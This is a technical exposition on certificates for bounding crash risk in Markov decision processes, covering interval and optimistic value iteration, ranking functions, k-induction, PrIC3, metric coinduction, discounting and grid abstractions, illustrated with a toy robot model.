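On the robot model, the upper sequence never changes. Dock's update depends only on its own value, so Dock stays at 1, which keeps Home and Edge at 1 as well. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) notes that on general MDPs the upper sequence often gives only this trivial bound. The remedy is to search the transition graph first and set the value of every state that cannot reach Crash to 0. With Dock at 0, the bounds at Home are 0.0826 and 0.1282 after seven rounds, and 0.0892 and 0.0985 after eleven.

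When the policy is open, the graph search is not enough to make the upper values for the highest risk converge. A policy may be able to keep the system forever inside a group of states, called an end component. The upper values of these states can then stay at 1 because they depend on each other, even if an exit leads to a much lower risk. Interval iteration has to merge each end component into a single state beforehand, which takes memory.

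The method that Hartmanns and Kaminski propose, optimistic value iteration, avoids the merging. It has four steps:

1. Run ordinary value iteration until the usual stopping rule applies.
2. Raise the resulting values slightly, for instance by a fixed percentage, and cap them at 1.
3. Apply B to the raised values. If none of them increases, they are a proven upper bound.
4. If none of them decreases, or one falls below the corresponding lower bound, abandon the guess and return to step 1 with a smaller threshold.

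If some values rise and others fall, the algorithm keeps applying B until one of these outcomes occurs. Suppose we pause the robot calculation after seven steps and raise the values by 5%, to 0.0868 at Home and 0.1735 at Edge. The check fails at Edge because B gives 0.1781, which is more than the raised value. After eleven steps, the raised values are 0.0937 and 0.1874, and the check passes because B gives 0.0937 and 0.1843.

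Hartmanns and Kaminski tested the method on 47 problems about probabilities and 47 about expected rewards. It finished on all of them and usually took less than 50% longer than plain value iteration, which returned some wrong answers. The method is not guaranteed to finish on every problem, because a correct upper bound can keep failing the one-step check.

Later researchers have tried to make better guesses. Winkler and Katoen (2023), in *Certificates for Probabilistic Pushdown Automata via Optimistic Value Iteration*, extend the method to a class of models for recursive programs. They raise different states by different amounts, calculated from an eigenvector. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes an algorithm that guesses the value of one state and treats that state as an end point. For the robot, one might guess 0.1 for Home.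 The value of Edge is then 0.19, and one step of B at Home gives 0.095, which is below the guess, so 0.1 is an upper bound.

### Lower bounds need a count of steps

A designer may also want to prove that a risk is at least some number, for instance to reject a policy. Reversing the check to x ≤ B(x) does not prove this. In the robot model, the function that is 1 everywhere satisfies x ≤ B(x), but the risk from Home is only 1/11. By the coinduction rule, x ≤ B(x) shows only that x is at most the greatest fixed point, which is 1 everywhere in this model. *Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) discusses the difficulty of proving lower bounds.

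The problem comes from Dock's equation, which holds for any risk assigned to Dock. The false proof that a crashed robot eventually docks used the same circular reasoning. A discount factor below 1 would remove the problem, but the result would no longer be the risk.

Chatterjee and colleagues remove the spurious solutions with a ranking function r that bounds the number of steps to an unsafe state. The function assigns each state a rank, either a whole number or infinity, and only unsafe states may have rank 0. Every other state with a finite rank must have at least one successor with a lower rank. The certificate may assign a positive risk only to states with a finite rank.

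For the learned policy, the distances to Crash from the previous section, such as 3 at Home, can serve as the ranks. Dock leads only to itself, so its rank must be infinite and its claimed risk must be 0. Suppose the claimed risk x is 0.09 at Home, 0.18 at Edge, 0 at Dock, and 1 at Slope and Crash. Applying B gives 0.09 at Home and 0.181 at Edge, so x ≤ B(x) holds. Together with the earlier upper bound, this proves that the risk from Home is between 9% and 10%.

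The ranking function ensures that such a claim x never exceeds the true risk. Suppose it did somewhere, and let m > 0 be the largest excess. At a state with excess m, the excess is at most the average over the successors, and no successor's excess is above m, so every successor also has excess m. The state's claimed risk is positive, so its rank is finite and some successor has a lower rank. Repeatedly moving to a lower-ranked successor therefore leads to an unsafe state with excess m. The true risk there is 1, so x would be 1 + m, which is impossible because x is at most 1.

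With several actions to choose from, there are four kinds of bound, and Chatterjee and colleagues give a certificate for each.

| Claim | Check on the probabilities x | Check on the ranks r |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy has risk at most x | Bmin(x) ≤ x | none |
| Every policy has risk at most x | Bmax(x) ≤ x | none |
| Every policy has risk at least x | x ≤ Bmin(x) | Under every action, some successor has a lower rank |
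| Some policy has risk at least x | x ≤ Bmax(x) | Under some action that supports x, some successor has a lower rank |

The checks on r apply at every safe state where x is positive. An action supports x at a state if the average of x over the action's successors is at least the value of x at that state. The last row uses this condition to keep false claims from passing. Suppose the robot could also wait at Edge. Someone could then claim a risk of 1 at Edge and 0.5 at Home, since waiting at Edge preserves the value 1. The action "back" can lead to Crash, but its average is only 0.55, so it does not support x at Edge. Only "wait" does, and it never brings the robot closer to Crash, so the certificate fails.

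### k-induction

A true upper bound can fail the one-step check because it is too loose at some states. Suppose an engineer cares only about Home and guesses 0.1 at Home, 0 at Dock and 1 at Edge, Slope and Crash. These are all correct upper bounds, but at Home B gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, which is more than 0.1, so the check fails.

k-induction uses more steps of lookahead before rejecting a guess u. For k = 2, it first improves u to v = min(B(u), u), the smaller of the old and new values at each state, and then checks whether B(v) ≤ u.

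| State | u | B(u) | v | B(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| Edge | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Slope | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crash | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B(v) is nowhere larger than u, so the check passes and the risk from Home is at most 10%. The engineer had not supplied a reasonable bound for Edge, but the first application of B produced one. For larger k, the improvement step runs k − 1 times before the final check.

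This is ordinary induction on a stronger claim. Since v ≤ u, B(v) ≤ B(u). If B(v) ≤ u as well, then B(v) ≤ min(B(u), u) = v, so v is itself a valid one-step certificate. *Piecewise Linear Expectation Analysis via k-Induction for Probabilistic Programs* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) restates this equivalence for general lattices and shows that taking the minimum with the latest guess instead of the original one produces the same sequence. In *The Algebra of Iterative Constructions*, Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2026) derive k-induction from a small set of algebraic laws and check the proof in Isabelle/HOL.

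In a finite table of states, each increase in k requires one more pass through the table. In a program with numerical variables, the bounds are formulas, and every minimum can split the states into more cases. Yang and colleagues report a combinatorial explosion as k grows, but good performance for small k. They also use this splitting to find bounds. In one example, a loop ends with probability one half in each round and otherwise increases x by 1 and then adds x to y. No single linear formula passes the ordinary check as an upper bound on the expected final y, but their method finds a two-piece formula that gives the exact answer, which is y once the loop has ended and x + y + 2 before that.

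### Property-directed reachability

Property-directed reachability builds the certificate step by step, guided by the claim to be proved. It began with IC3, an algorithm for hardware and software without probabilities, which constructs an invariant set by ruling out, one at a time, states that could lead to failure. *PrIC3* (Batz, Junges and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to MDPs.

To prove that the risk from the starting state is at most λ, their algorithm maintains a sequence of functions u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on, which they call frames. The frames must satisfy four conditions:

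1. u₀ is 1 at unsafe states and 0 elsewhere.
2. Each frame is at most the next one.
3. Each frame is at most λ at the starting state.
4. B(uᵢ) ≤ uᵢ₊₁ for each i.

These conditions make uᵢ an upper bound on the probability of failing within i steps. If two neighbouring frames uᵢ and uᵢ₊₁ are equal, condition 4 becomes B(uᵢ) ≤ uᵢ, and uᵢ is then an upper bound on the probability of ever failing.

For the robot and λ = 0.1, the algorithm starts with u₁ equal to 1 everywhere and lowers its value at Home to 0.1. It then adds u₂, also equal to 1 everywhere, and tries to lower its value at Home too. Condition 4 prevents this because the average of u₁ over Edge and Dock is 1. The algorithm must first lower u₁ at Edge and Dock until the two values average at most 0.1. If it picks 0.2 for Edge and 0 for Dock, the next round requires the same values in u₂, and condition 4 permits them. The two frames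 are then equal, and both match the guess that passed the one-step check above.

The choice of 0.2 and 0 was lucky. The pairs 0.1 and 0.1, or 0 and 0.2, have the same average but can never lead to a proof, because they set the risk at Edge below its true value of about 0.18. Batz and colleagues say that choosing well among the infinitely many pairs is roughly as hard as solving the whole problem, so they rely on rough estimates of the risk, for example from simulation or a few rounds of value iteration. If the estimates are bad, the search may waste time, but any proof it finds is still valid.

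A failed attempt does not show that the claim is false either. In a system without probabilities, one path to an unsafe state refutes safety, but refuting the claim that the robot's risk is at most 7% takes more than one path. The direct path from Home to Crash has probability 0.05, and the path that goes round the loop once adds 0.0225, which brings the total to 0.0725. When PrIC3 fails, it returns the part of the model that it has visited. Another algorithm calculates the risk inside that part, and if the result is above λ, the claim is false. Otherwise PrIC3 improves its estimates and tries again.

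In *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction*, Polgreen, Brain and colleagues (2019) had earlier used a different method for models with a fixed policy. Like IC3, their algorithm identifies the states that can never reach an unsafe one. It collects linear inequalities about the remaining states until these determine whether the claim holds. They found it useful for rare failures in some models where the established tool PRISM could not finish.

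Storm, a widely used model checker, was much faster than PrIC3 on most of the test models. But PrIC3 handled some very large but simply structured models that Storm could not analyse within 15 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory. For one with 10¹² states and a true risk of 0.394, PrIC3 proved in six seconds that the risk was at most 0.4. This depended on fitting a polynomial to extend a bound from one state to many similar ones.

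Kori, Ascari and colleagues (2023) developed a more general version in *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis*. It builds a possible proof and a possible refutation side by side, using each to narrow the search for the other. They prove that, for certain ways of making its choices, the algorithm always finishes when the claim is false, but they have no such guarantee when the claim is true.

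### Certificates that a separate program can check

Chatterjee and colleagues added their certificates to Storm, which now computes an upper and a lower bound for every state, with a relative difference of at most 10⁻⁶. Their verified checker works with exact fractions. Their proofs do not cover the code that builds the MDP from a higher-level description or the code that reads the files.

Exact fractions matter because the inequalities must hold exactly. A checker that ignored violations of up to one in a million would accept a risk of 0 at the leaky Dock. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic can also make a nearly perfect certificate fail, because rounding can make a value rise slightly when it should fall. In the experiments, interval iteration with standard rounding produced many invalid certificates. Rounding upper bounds up and lower bounds down reduced their number, as did replacing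 x with a weighted average of x and B(x) in each round, which makes the values move steadily in one direction.

At least one of two methods, this improved form of interval iteration and an exact algorithm, produced a valid certificate for 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Neither method was consistently better. Producing certificates typically made the exact algorithm take up to twice as long, and interval iteration about 1.5 to 4 times as long. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. The verified checker took a few seconds for 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for a million, much of it spent reading the input. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the new Storm code during development.

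### A learned policy for maintaining bridges

Model checkers can analyse a neural network policy in this way if the model has finitely many states, because the network only has to supply one action for each state. Gross (2026) demonstrates this in *COOL-MC* on a policy for maintaining three bridges. Each bridge has a condition from 9 (excellent) down to 0 (failed), and the policy divides a limited budget, renewed every four years, between minor repairs, major repairs and replacements. Gross trained the policy, a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons, for 10,000 episodes.

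The tool COOL-MC starts from the initial state, computes the network's action, adds every state that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. This produced a Markov chain of 27,856 states, compared with 156,579 in the full MDP. Storm then calculated a 3.55% probability that at least one bridge fails. The lowest achievable probability in this model is 0, so the training left avoidable risk. Gross invented most of the deterioration probabilities, so the figure does not measure the risk to real bridges.

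The 3.55% is also a finite-horizon risk, although the query is for the probability that a bridge *ever* fails. The year is part of the state, and the model ends after year 20. Value iteration therefore has no stopping problem, because its values are final after about twenty rounds, but the result does not bound the risk after year 20. If every 20-year period carried the same risk, the chance of 200 years without a failure would be about 70%, and the chance of never failing would be zero.

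The training horizon appears to have shaped the policy. When Gross altered the network's input so that it always indicated one of the last four years, while the bridges aged as before, the failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. The policy had learned to spend less on maintenance near the end of the episode, because a failure after year 20 would not reduce its reward.

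## Metric coinduction and properties that survive the limit

The certificates for bounding risk all compared a guess with its one-step update using the order ≤, while metric coinduction uses distance. It can prove facts that are not upper or lower bounds, such as that one policy is at least as risky as another, but it needs an operator that brings any two guesses closer together. The risk operator B does not do this for the robot, because it never changes Dock's value. Multiplying future risk by a discount factor below 1 makes the operator do this, but the result is then no longer the probability of ever crashing.

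### The rule and its proof

The distance between two functions on states is their largest difference at any state. A map H is a contraction if, for some fixed c < 1, the distance between H(u) and H(v) is at most c times the distance between u and v, for all u and v. H is eventually contractive if applying it some fixed number of times gives a contraction. A space is complete if every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. A property is closed if, whenever every term of a convergent sequence has the property, the limit has it too.

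Kozen and Ruozzi (2009), in *Applications of Metric Coinduction*, state the rule for an eventually contractive map H on a complete metric space. Suppose that a property

1. is closed,
2. holds of at least one point, and
3. holds of H(u) whenever it holds of u.

Then it holds of the unique fixed point of H.

The proof uses Banach's fixed-point theorem. Let H be a contraction and start from any point u. Each step from one iterate to the next is at most c times as long as the step before, so the steps after the nth add up to at most cⁿ/(1 − c) times the first one. The iterates therefore get arbitrarily close to one another and converge. Their limit is a fixed point because H is continuous. It is the only one, because the distance between two fixed points would be at most c times itself, and hence zero. Now choose u to have the property. Every iterate then has it by condition 3, and so does the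 limit by condition 1.

If Hⁿ is a contraction but H is not, the same argument shows that the unique fixed point u* of Hⁿ has the property. Since H(u*) is also a fixed point of Hⁿ, it must equal u*, so u* is a fixed point of H as well. Kozen (2007) had already given this proof in *Coinductive Proof Principles for Stochastic Processes*.

To apply the rule to the robot, let B_γ be the operator that returns 1 at Crash and γ times the average of the successors' values at every other state. If each value changes by at most d, the average also changes by at most d, so B_γ is a contraction with factor γ. Its fixed point is the discounted risk, in which a crash at step t counts as γ^t instead of 1. With γ = 0.99, the learned policy's discounted risk is 0.0868 at Home, slightly below the true risk of 0.0909.

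The rule can compare two policies without calculating the discounted risk of either. Let x be a guess at the discounted risk of the learned policy, and y a guess at that of the policy that parks at Edge. The goal is to prove that y ≤ x at every state. An update may not preserve this property, because parking replaces y(Edge) with γ · y(Dock), which could be large. Requiring also that y(Dock) = 0 and that no value is negative fixes this. One update then gives y(Edge) = 0, which is at most the new x(Edge), and the other states are immediate. The strengthened property is also closed and holds when both guesses are zero everywhere, so by the rule, parking has at most the learned policy's discounted risk from every state.

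Kozen applied the rule to functions with no simple formula. He studied programs that flip a coin with one bias to simulate a coin with another. For the simplest program, the expected number of flips is a linear function of the desired bias. A modified program stops sooner on some sequences of flips but later on others, so comparing the two flip by flip does not work. The modified program's expected number of flips is a fractal with jumps in every interval. Kozen showed that if a guess for this function lies below the simplest program's line, so does the guess after one step. By the rule, the fractal itself lies on or below the line.

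### What makes this coinduction

A coalgebra is an object with a map that describes one step of its behaviour. A coalgebra is final if every other coalgebra of the same kind has exactly one structure-preserving map into it, and coinductive proofs rely on this property. To express their rule this way, Kozen and Ruozzi take nonempty closed sets as the objects and draw an arrow from each set to each of its nonempty closed subsets. A set is a coalgebra if it contains its own image under H, which is condition 3. The final coalgebra is the set containing only the fixed point u*. Finality means that every nonempty closed set preserved by H contains u*, which is their rule.

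By the order-theoretic coinduction rule, if x ≤ F(x), then x is below the greatest fixed point of F. This rule needs no distance and works even when F has many fixed points, but it proves only lower bounds on the greatest one. Metric coinduction can prove any closed property, but it requires a map with a single fixed point.

The name "metric coinduction" is partly a matter of taste, since the proof is an ordinary induction on the number of iterations followed by a limit. Mardare, Panangaden and Plotkin (2021), in *Fixed-Points for Quantitative Equational Logics*, call Kozen's principle the quantitative version of Scott induction. Scott induction is a method for proving properties of a least fixed point by starting from the smallest element and passing to the limit. The metric rule can start from any point that has the property.

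### Upper and lower bounds from one fixed point

Feys, Hansen and Moss (2018), in *Long-Term Values in Markov Decision Processes, (Co)Algebraically*, combine distance with order. They consider a complete metric space with an order in which "at most x" and "at least x" are closed properties for every x. If F is an order-preserving contraction with fixed point x*, then

- F(x) ≤ x implies x* ≤ x,
- x ≤ F(x) implies x ≤ x*.

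They call this contraction (co)induction. The first claim follows from metric coinduction with the property "at most x". The point x has this property, and if y ≤ x, then F(y) ≤ F(x) ≤ x, so F preserves it. The second claim follows by reversing the inequalities.

These rules look like the two from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, but a contraction has only one fixed point, so both rules bound the same point. Proving a lower bound on the discounted risk therefore requires no ranking function.

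Feys and colleagues use the second rule to prove the policy improvement theorem. Suppose that, from every state, taking one step with a new policy and then collecting the old policy's value is at least as good as following the old policy. Then following the new policy forever is also at least as good. Let V be the old policy's value, V′ the new policy's value, and F the new policy's one-step operator. The assumption is V ≤ F(V), and the rule gives V ≤ V′.

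The theorem can fail without discounting. Suppose the parking robot could also wait at Edge, and the goal is to reach Dock. Parking from Edge reaches Dock with probability 1. Waiting one step and then parking also does so with probability 1, so waiting passes the one-step check, but a robot that always waits never reaches Dock. With γ = 0.99, parking at Edge has value 0.99, while waiting one step first has value 0.9801, so waiting fails the check.

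Kozen and Ruozzi cover models with infinitely many states or actions, provided that the one-step operators are order-preserving, uniformly bounded and contractive with a common factor c. They prove that randomised policies have no advantage over deterministic ones. They also show that if every action a policy chooses comes within δ of the best one-step result, calculated with the optimal values, then the policy's value is within δ/(1 − c) of the optimum. For c = 0.99, this bound is 100δ.

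Feys and colleagues also describe a policy in an MDP as a coalgebra, a map that sends each state to its reward and the probabilities of its successors. They characterise the policy's long-term value as the unique bounded function compatible with that map. Part of this construction fails for the optimal value, because taking a maximum over actions does not commute with averaging. Their contribution is the proof method, which others could turn into machine-checked proofs, and they do not claim new results about MDPs.

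### Machine-checked convergence proofs

In *CertRL*, Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues (2020) formalised metric coinduction and its ordered version in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. They used both in what they believe was the first formal proof that value iteration and policy iteration converge. Value iteration here uses the optimality operator, which takes the best action in each state. Policy iteration alternates between calculating a policy's value and improving the policy.

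Their main results cover MDPs with finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities and rewards, and a discount factor below 1. The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state. The proof that value iteration finds the optimal value has three steps:

1. The optimality operator is an order-preserving contraction, so value iteration converges to its unique fixed point, V.
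2. For any policy, one step of its own operator gives at most the result of the optimality operator. The policy's value W is therefore at most the optimality operator's output at W, and by the ordered rule W ≤ V.
3. The greedy policy picks a best action in each state, judged by V. Its own operator leaves V unchanged, so its value is V.

Policy iteration stops because there are only finitely many policies and each round produces one at least as good as the last. Vajjha and colleagues point out that a common textbook proof of policy improvement expands an infinite sum term by term, while they check a single step. Their formal proof of step 3 takes about 15 lines. For finite horizons, where the policy may change over time, they also prove that applying the optimality operator n times, starting from zero, gives the best value over n steps.

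None of these theorems proves that the resulting policy is safe. In the library's example, a turtle on a five-by-five grid loses 10 points for visiting a red square and gains 1 or 2 points for other squares. The theorems guarantee that value iteration converges to the best discounted total, whether or not the best policy risks a red square. Vajjha and colleagues note that formal proofs in safe reinforcement learning, including shielding, typically establish a safety constraint but not that learning converges. They left a combined proof to future work.

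CertRL defines a policy's value as a sum over time steps of discounted expected rewards. In *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes*, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2023) use Isabelle/HOL to construct the probability space of infinite runs, define the value from rewards along a run, and then prove the two definitions equivalent. Their definition is closer to infinite-horizon safety, since "the robot never crashes" is a statement about whole runs. They also allow policies that are random or depend on the past, and parts of their theory cover infinitely many discrete states. Like CertRL, they assume a discount factor below 1 when time is unlimited.

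They also produced verified programs that can run, which CertRL did not aim to do. These programs solve planning problems with millions of transitions. To save time, ordinary floating-point code can perform all the iterations except the last, which the verified program carries out to check the result, as a trusted program does with a certificate.

*TorchLean* (2026) describes a neural network library that includes statements, written in the proof assistant Lean, that discounted one-step operators are order-preserving and contractive on bounded value functions.

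### Learning from samples

A reinforcement learning program usually does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot apply B_γ exactly. The Q-learning algorithm instead estimates the value of each action in each state and adjusts that estimate part of the way towards the outcome it has just observed. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) therefore classifies CertRL and the Isabelle work as formalising dynamic programming, in which the algorithm itself involves no randomness.

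Sampling breaks condition 3. Suppose a program estimates the learned policy's discounted risk at Edge as 0.175, which is nearly exact, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation. If the robot then slips onto Slope, the observed value is about 0.98, and the estimate rises to about 0.26. The fixed point satisfies the property "the estimate at Edge is at most 0.2", and so did the estimate before the update, but the updated estimate does not.

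Zhang instead used the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which concerns random quantities whose expected increases add up to a finite total. He used it to give the first formal proof, in Lean, that Q-learning converges with probability one when it learns from a single continuing run. He proved the same for linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates a fixed policy's value as a weighted sum of features. Both proofs assume a finite, discounted MDP and a fixed policy that collects the data.

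In *Universal Reinforcement Learning in Coalgebras*, Mahadevan (2025) proposes treating sampling-based learning as a stochastic form of metric coinduction. Part of the draft covers asynchronous updates, in which several processors update different components of an estimate, sometimes using outdated values of the others. Dimitri Bertsekas and John Tsitsiklis had proved that such updates converge under two conditions involving a shrinking sequence of sets of estimates. Mahadevan asserts that these conditions also make the update map eventually contractive in some metric, but he does not prove this where he introduces the rule. The claim needs a proof because an update that uses outdated values depends on more than the current estimate, so the points of the space would at least have to include the old values.

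Mahadevan (2026) makes a more cautious claim in his later paper, *Universal Decision Learners*. He notes that his categorical construction does not by itself prove convergence, and that contraction has to be proved separately for each application. He proves it for finite discounted MDPs, the case that CertRL had covered.

### What happens when a condition fails

A property that is not closed can hold at every finite stage and fail in the limit. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.5 at each step. Its one-step operator maps an estimate r of the failure risk to 0.5 + 0.5r, which is a contraction with factor 0.5 even without discounting. The property "the risk is below 1" holds at r = 0, and the operator preserves it. The risk over n steps is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so the property holds at every finite horizon, but it fails over unlimited time because the risk there is 1.

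The same applies to the leaky Dock. A designer who argues that the robot there always has some chance of surviving the next thousand steps is relying on the survival probability being above zero, which is not a closed property.

Statements that compare risks using ≤, ≥ or = are closed, and so is any set of them joined by "and", even an infinite set. Statements with < or > usually are not. Replacing "below 1" with "at most 0.99" gives a closed property, but the machine's operator sends 0.99 to 0.995 and so does not preserve the property, which means the false proof now fails at condition 3.

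Completeness matters for a similar reason. If the space of possible risks contains only the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, then every risk in it satisfies "below 1", so the property is trivially closed. The operator is still a contraction, but it has no fixed point in this space because the only candidate is 1. Condition 2 excludes contradictory properties such as "the risk at Home is both 0 and 1", which is closed and which every operator preserves because no guess satisfies it.

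The robot at the intact Dock shows why the map has to be contractive. The property "the risk at Dock is 1" is closed and holds for the guess that is 1 everywhere. The undiscounted operator B preserves this property because it leaves Dock's value unchanged, but the true risk at Dock is 0. If two guesses differ only at Dock, applying B any number of times leaves them equally far apart there, so B is not even eventually contractive. The property holds for B's greatest fixed point but not for its least, which is the true risk.

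Fixing Dock's value at 0 removes the false solutions. In the intact model, B is then eventually contractive without discounting, because applying B twice at least halves every distance, although applying it once may not shrink it.

### Discounting changes the question

With γ = 0.99, the false claim about Dock fails condition 3, because B_γ turns a value of 1 at Dock into 0.99. Applying B_γ repeatedly drives the value to 0, which is correct for the intact Dock.

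The discounted risk is the true risk in a different model, in which someone safely switches the robot off with probability 1 − γ before each step. The robot is still running at step t with probability γ^t, so the probability that it crashes before being switched off equals the discounted risk. With γ = 0.99, the robot completes 99 steps on average. At the leaky Dock, where the chance of a crash is one in a million per step, the discounted risk is therefore only about 99 in a million, or roughly 0.0001.

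| γ | Average steps before switch-off | Discounted risk, Home, intact | Discounted risk, Dock, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.0868 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.0909 | 0.0099 |
| 0.999999 | 999,999 | 0.0909 | 0.50 |
| 0.99999999 | about 100 million | 0.0909 | 0.99 |
| no discounting | unlimited | 0.0909 | 1 |

At Home in the intact model, most crashes happen within a few steps, so discounting makes little difference. At the leaky Dock, a typical crash takes about a million steps, so the discounted risk is close to the true risk only if the average time before switch-off is much longer than that.

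Discounting can also reverse the ranking of policies. Suppose a robot can choose between the leaky dock and a sound one that never fails, but going to the sound dock carries a one-off crash risk of 0.001. The true risks are 1 for the leaky dock and 0.001 for the sound one. With γ = 0.99, the discounted risks are about 0.0001 and 0.001, so the leaky dock appears ten times safer. This is a finite, discounted MDP of the kind CertRL covers. If the only reward is −1 for a crash, policy iteration provably selects the dock where the robot is certain to crash.

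In the countdown example, picking the number m gives a discounted risk of γ^m, which approaches 0 as m grows, although failure is certain. Discounting makes the finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon value, but that value is the discounted risk rather than the probability of ever failing.

### What a discounted bound still proves

A discounted crash counts for at most 1, so the discounted risk is at most the true risk, and any lower bound on the discounted risk also holds for the true risk. For the learned policy, we can guess 0.08 at Home, 0.165 at Edge, 0.99 at Slope, 0 at Dock and 1 at Crash. With γ = 0.99, applying B_γ gives about 0.082 at Home and 0.169 at Edge and leaves the other values unchanged. No value falls, so by the ordered rule the true risk from Home is at least 8%. This proof needs no ranking function, but its bound is weaker than the 9% proved with one.

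An upper bound on the discounted risk guarantees the same bound on the true risk only if it is 0. For any γ above 0, a possible crash at any step adds to the discounted risk, so the discounted risk is zero exactly when the true risk is zero. An estimate close to zero does not show that the true risk is zero, which matters when a neural network supplies the estimate.

A positive upper bound on the discounted risk can still be useful over a finite horizon. A crash within n steps has a weight of at least γⁿ, so if the discounted risk is at most d, the n-step risk is at most d/γⁿ. At the leaky Dock with γ = 0.99, the bound on the 100-step risk is about 0.00027, while the true risk is about 0.0001. The bound grows with n and exceeds 1 beyond about 917 steps, so it no longer limits the risk.

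To bound the risk over unlimited time, a designer also needs the probability that the robot is still undecided after n steps, meaning that it has neither crashed nor reached a place where it is safe forever. The true risk of ever crashing is at most d/γⁿ plus this probability. Under the learned policy in the intact model, a robot starting from Home has a probability of about 0.004 of still being undecided after 13 steps. Its discounted risk is 0.0868, so its true risk is at most 0.099 + 0.004, or about 10.3%. In the leaky model, the robot never reaches a place where it is safe forever, so it stays undecided until it crashes and the method gives no useful bound.

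For a fixed policy, the discounted risk rises to the true risk as γ approaches 1. But for any fixed γ below 1, the discounted risk can be far below the true risk if the chance of failure at each step is small enough.

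## Why small modelling errors can destroy an infinite-horizon guarantee

Value iteration and its certificates need a finite table of states, but a robot's position can take infinitely many values, so engineers often analyse a finite model of the system instead. This model is slightly wrong at every step. A fine enough model keeps the total error small over a fixed number of steps, but over unlimited time an error too small to measure can change the probability of staying safe from 1 to 0.

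### Replacing a continuous system with a grid

This example uses the line-following robot again with new numbers, and x is its sideways distance in metres. At each step, the policy removes a fifth of x and the floor adds a random disturbance w, so the next distance is 0.8x + w. The robot is safe while x is between −0.5 and 0.5. The disturbance is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01.

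Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems*, survey the usual way to build a finite model, or finite abstraction, of such a system. For the robot, the construction has three steps:

1. Cut the safe interval into cells, say 1,000 cells of one millimetre each, and add a single unsafe state for everything outside.
2. Pick a representative point in each cell, such as its midpoint.
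3. For each cell, calculate the probability that a robot at the midpoint lands in each of the 1,000 cells or outside.

The result is a Markov chain with 1,001 states. If the policy has not been chosen yet, the engineer also divides the range of actions, which gives a finite MDP. A program then chooses an action for each cell, and the real controller applies the action for the cell that contains the current position.

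The real robot is rarely exactly at a midpoint. Let λ be the most that this can change the probability of any event at the next step. The error in the n-step safety probability is then at most λn, by induction on n. With one more step, starting at the midpoint instead of the true position adds an error of at most λ, and the errors at the next states average at most λn, so the total is at most λ(n + 1).

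With one-millimetre cells, the true position is at most 0.5 mm from the midpoint, which shifts the expected next position by at most 0.4 mm. This makes λ about 0.016, so the error bound exceeds 1 from step 63 and gives no information. Keeping the error below 0.1 for a million steps would require about 160 million cells. A robot with two coordinates would need the square of that number at the same spacing. Lavaei and colleagues call this exponential growth in the number of cells with the number of coordinates the curse of dimensionality.

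No grid is fine enough for unlimited time, because λn grows without limit for any λ above 0. *Characterization and Computation of Infinite-Horizon Specifications over Markov Processes* (Tkachev and Abate, 2014) gives this as the reason the established grid methods do not apply directly to infinite-horizon properties.

### An arbitrarily small error that changes the answer from 1 to 0

Since λn is only an upper bound, a better analysis might seem able to replace it with one that stops growing. Tkachev and Abate prove that this is impossible in general. They start with any system that can stay in its safe set forever with probability 1 from at least one state, and change its transition law as follows:

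- With probability 1 − δ, the system moves as before.
- With probability δ, it jumps to a random state. The distribution of this state is always the same and gives some probability q > 0 to states outside the safe set.

The change alters the probability of any next-step event by at most δ, which can be as small as one likes. But from every safe state, the new system leaves the safe set at the next step with probability at least δq. Its probability of staying safe for n steps is therefore at most (1 − δq)ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. So the probability of staying safe forever is 0 from every state, although it was 1 from some states before the change.

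The leaky dock is the same construction with δ set to one in a million and every jump landing in Crash, except that jumps happen only at Dock.

As with the leaky dock, no amount of data can rule out such a change. Tkachev and Abate point out that if a transition law comes purely from interpolating between measurements, a negligible adjustment to it removes every set in which the system could stay forever. Evidence for such a set has to come from knowledge of how the system works, for instance that a mechanical latch holds the robot at Dock.

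### When the safety operator is a contraction

For some systems, a finite-horizon calculation can approximate the infinite-horizon answer as closely as desired. Tkachev and Abate characterise these systems using a one-step operator S for the probability of staying safe. Given a function v on states, S(v) is 0 at every unsafe state. At a safe state, it is the average of v over the possible next states. Applying S n times to the function that is 1 on the safe set and 0 elsewhere gives the probability of staying safe for n steps.

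The probability of staying safe forever, v, is the largest solution of v = S(v) that never exceeds 1. Since S is linear, 0 is always a solution, and any multiple of a solution is also a solution. If c is the maximum (or least upper bound) of v over all starting states, then c is either 0 or 1. This is because if c is above 0, v/c is also a solution that never exceeds 1. Since v is the largest such solution, v/c ≤ v, so c must be 1. In the intact robot model, the maximum is 1, at Dock, and in the leaky model it is 0.

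The paper's main theorem assumes that the safe set is compact, which for a robot's coordinates means closed and bounded. It also assumes that the transition law is weakly continuous, meaning that the average of any bounded continuous function over the next state depends continuously on the current state. The second assumption holds whenever the next state is a continuous function of the current state and an independent disturbance.

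The theorem also uses absorbing sets. A set is absorbing if, from each of its states, the next state lies in the set with probability 1. It is the probabilistic counterpart of an invariant set, which allows no exceptions even with probability zero. Under the two assumptions, the following statements are equivalent:

1. The safe set has no absorbing subset, apart from the empty set.
2. For some number m, applying S m times is a contraction.
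3. The equation v = S(v) has only one bounded solution, which is 0 everywhere.
4. The probability of staying safe forever is 0 from every state.

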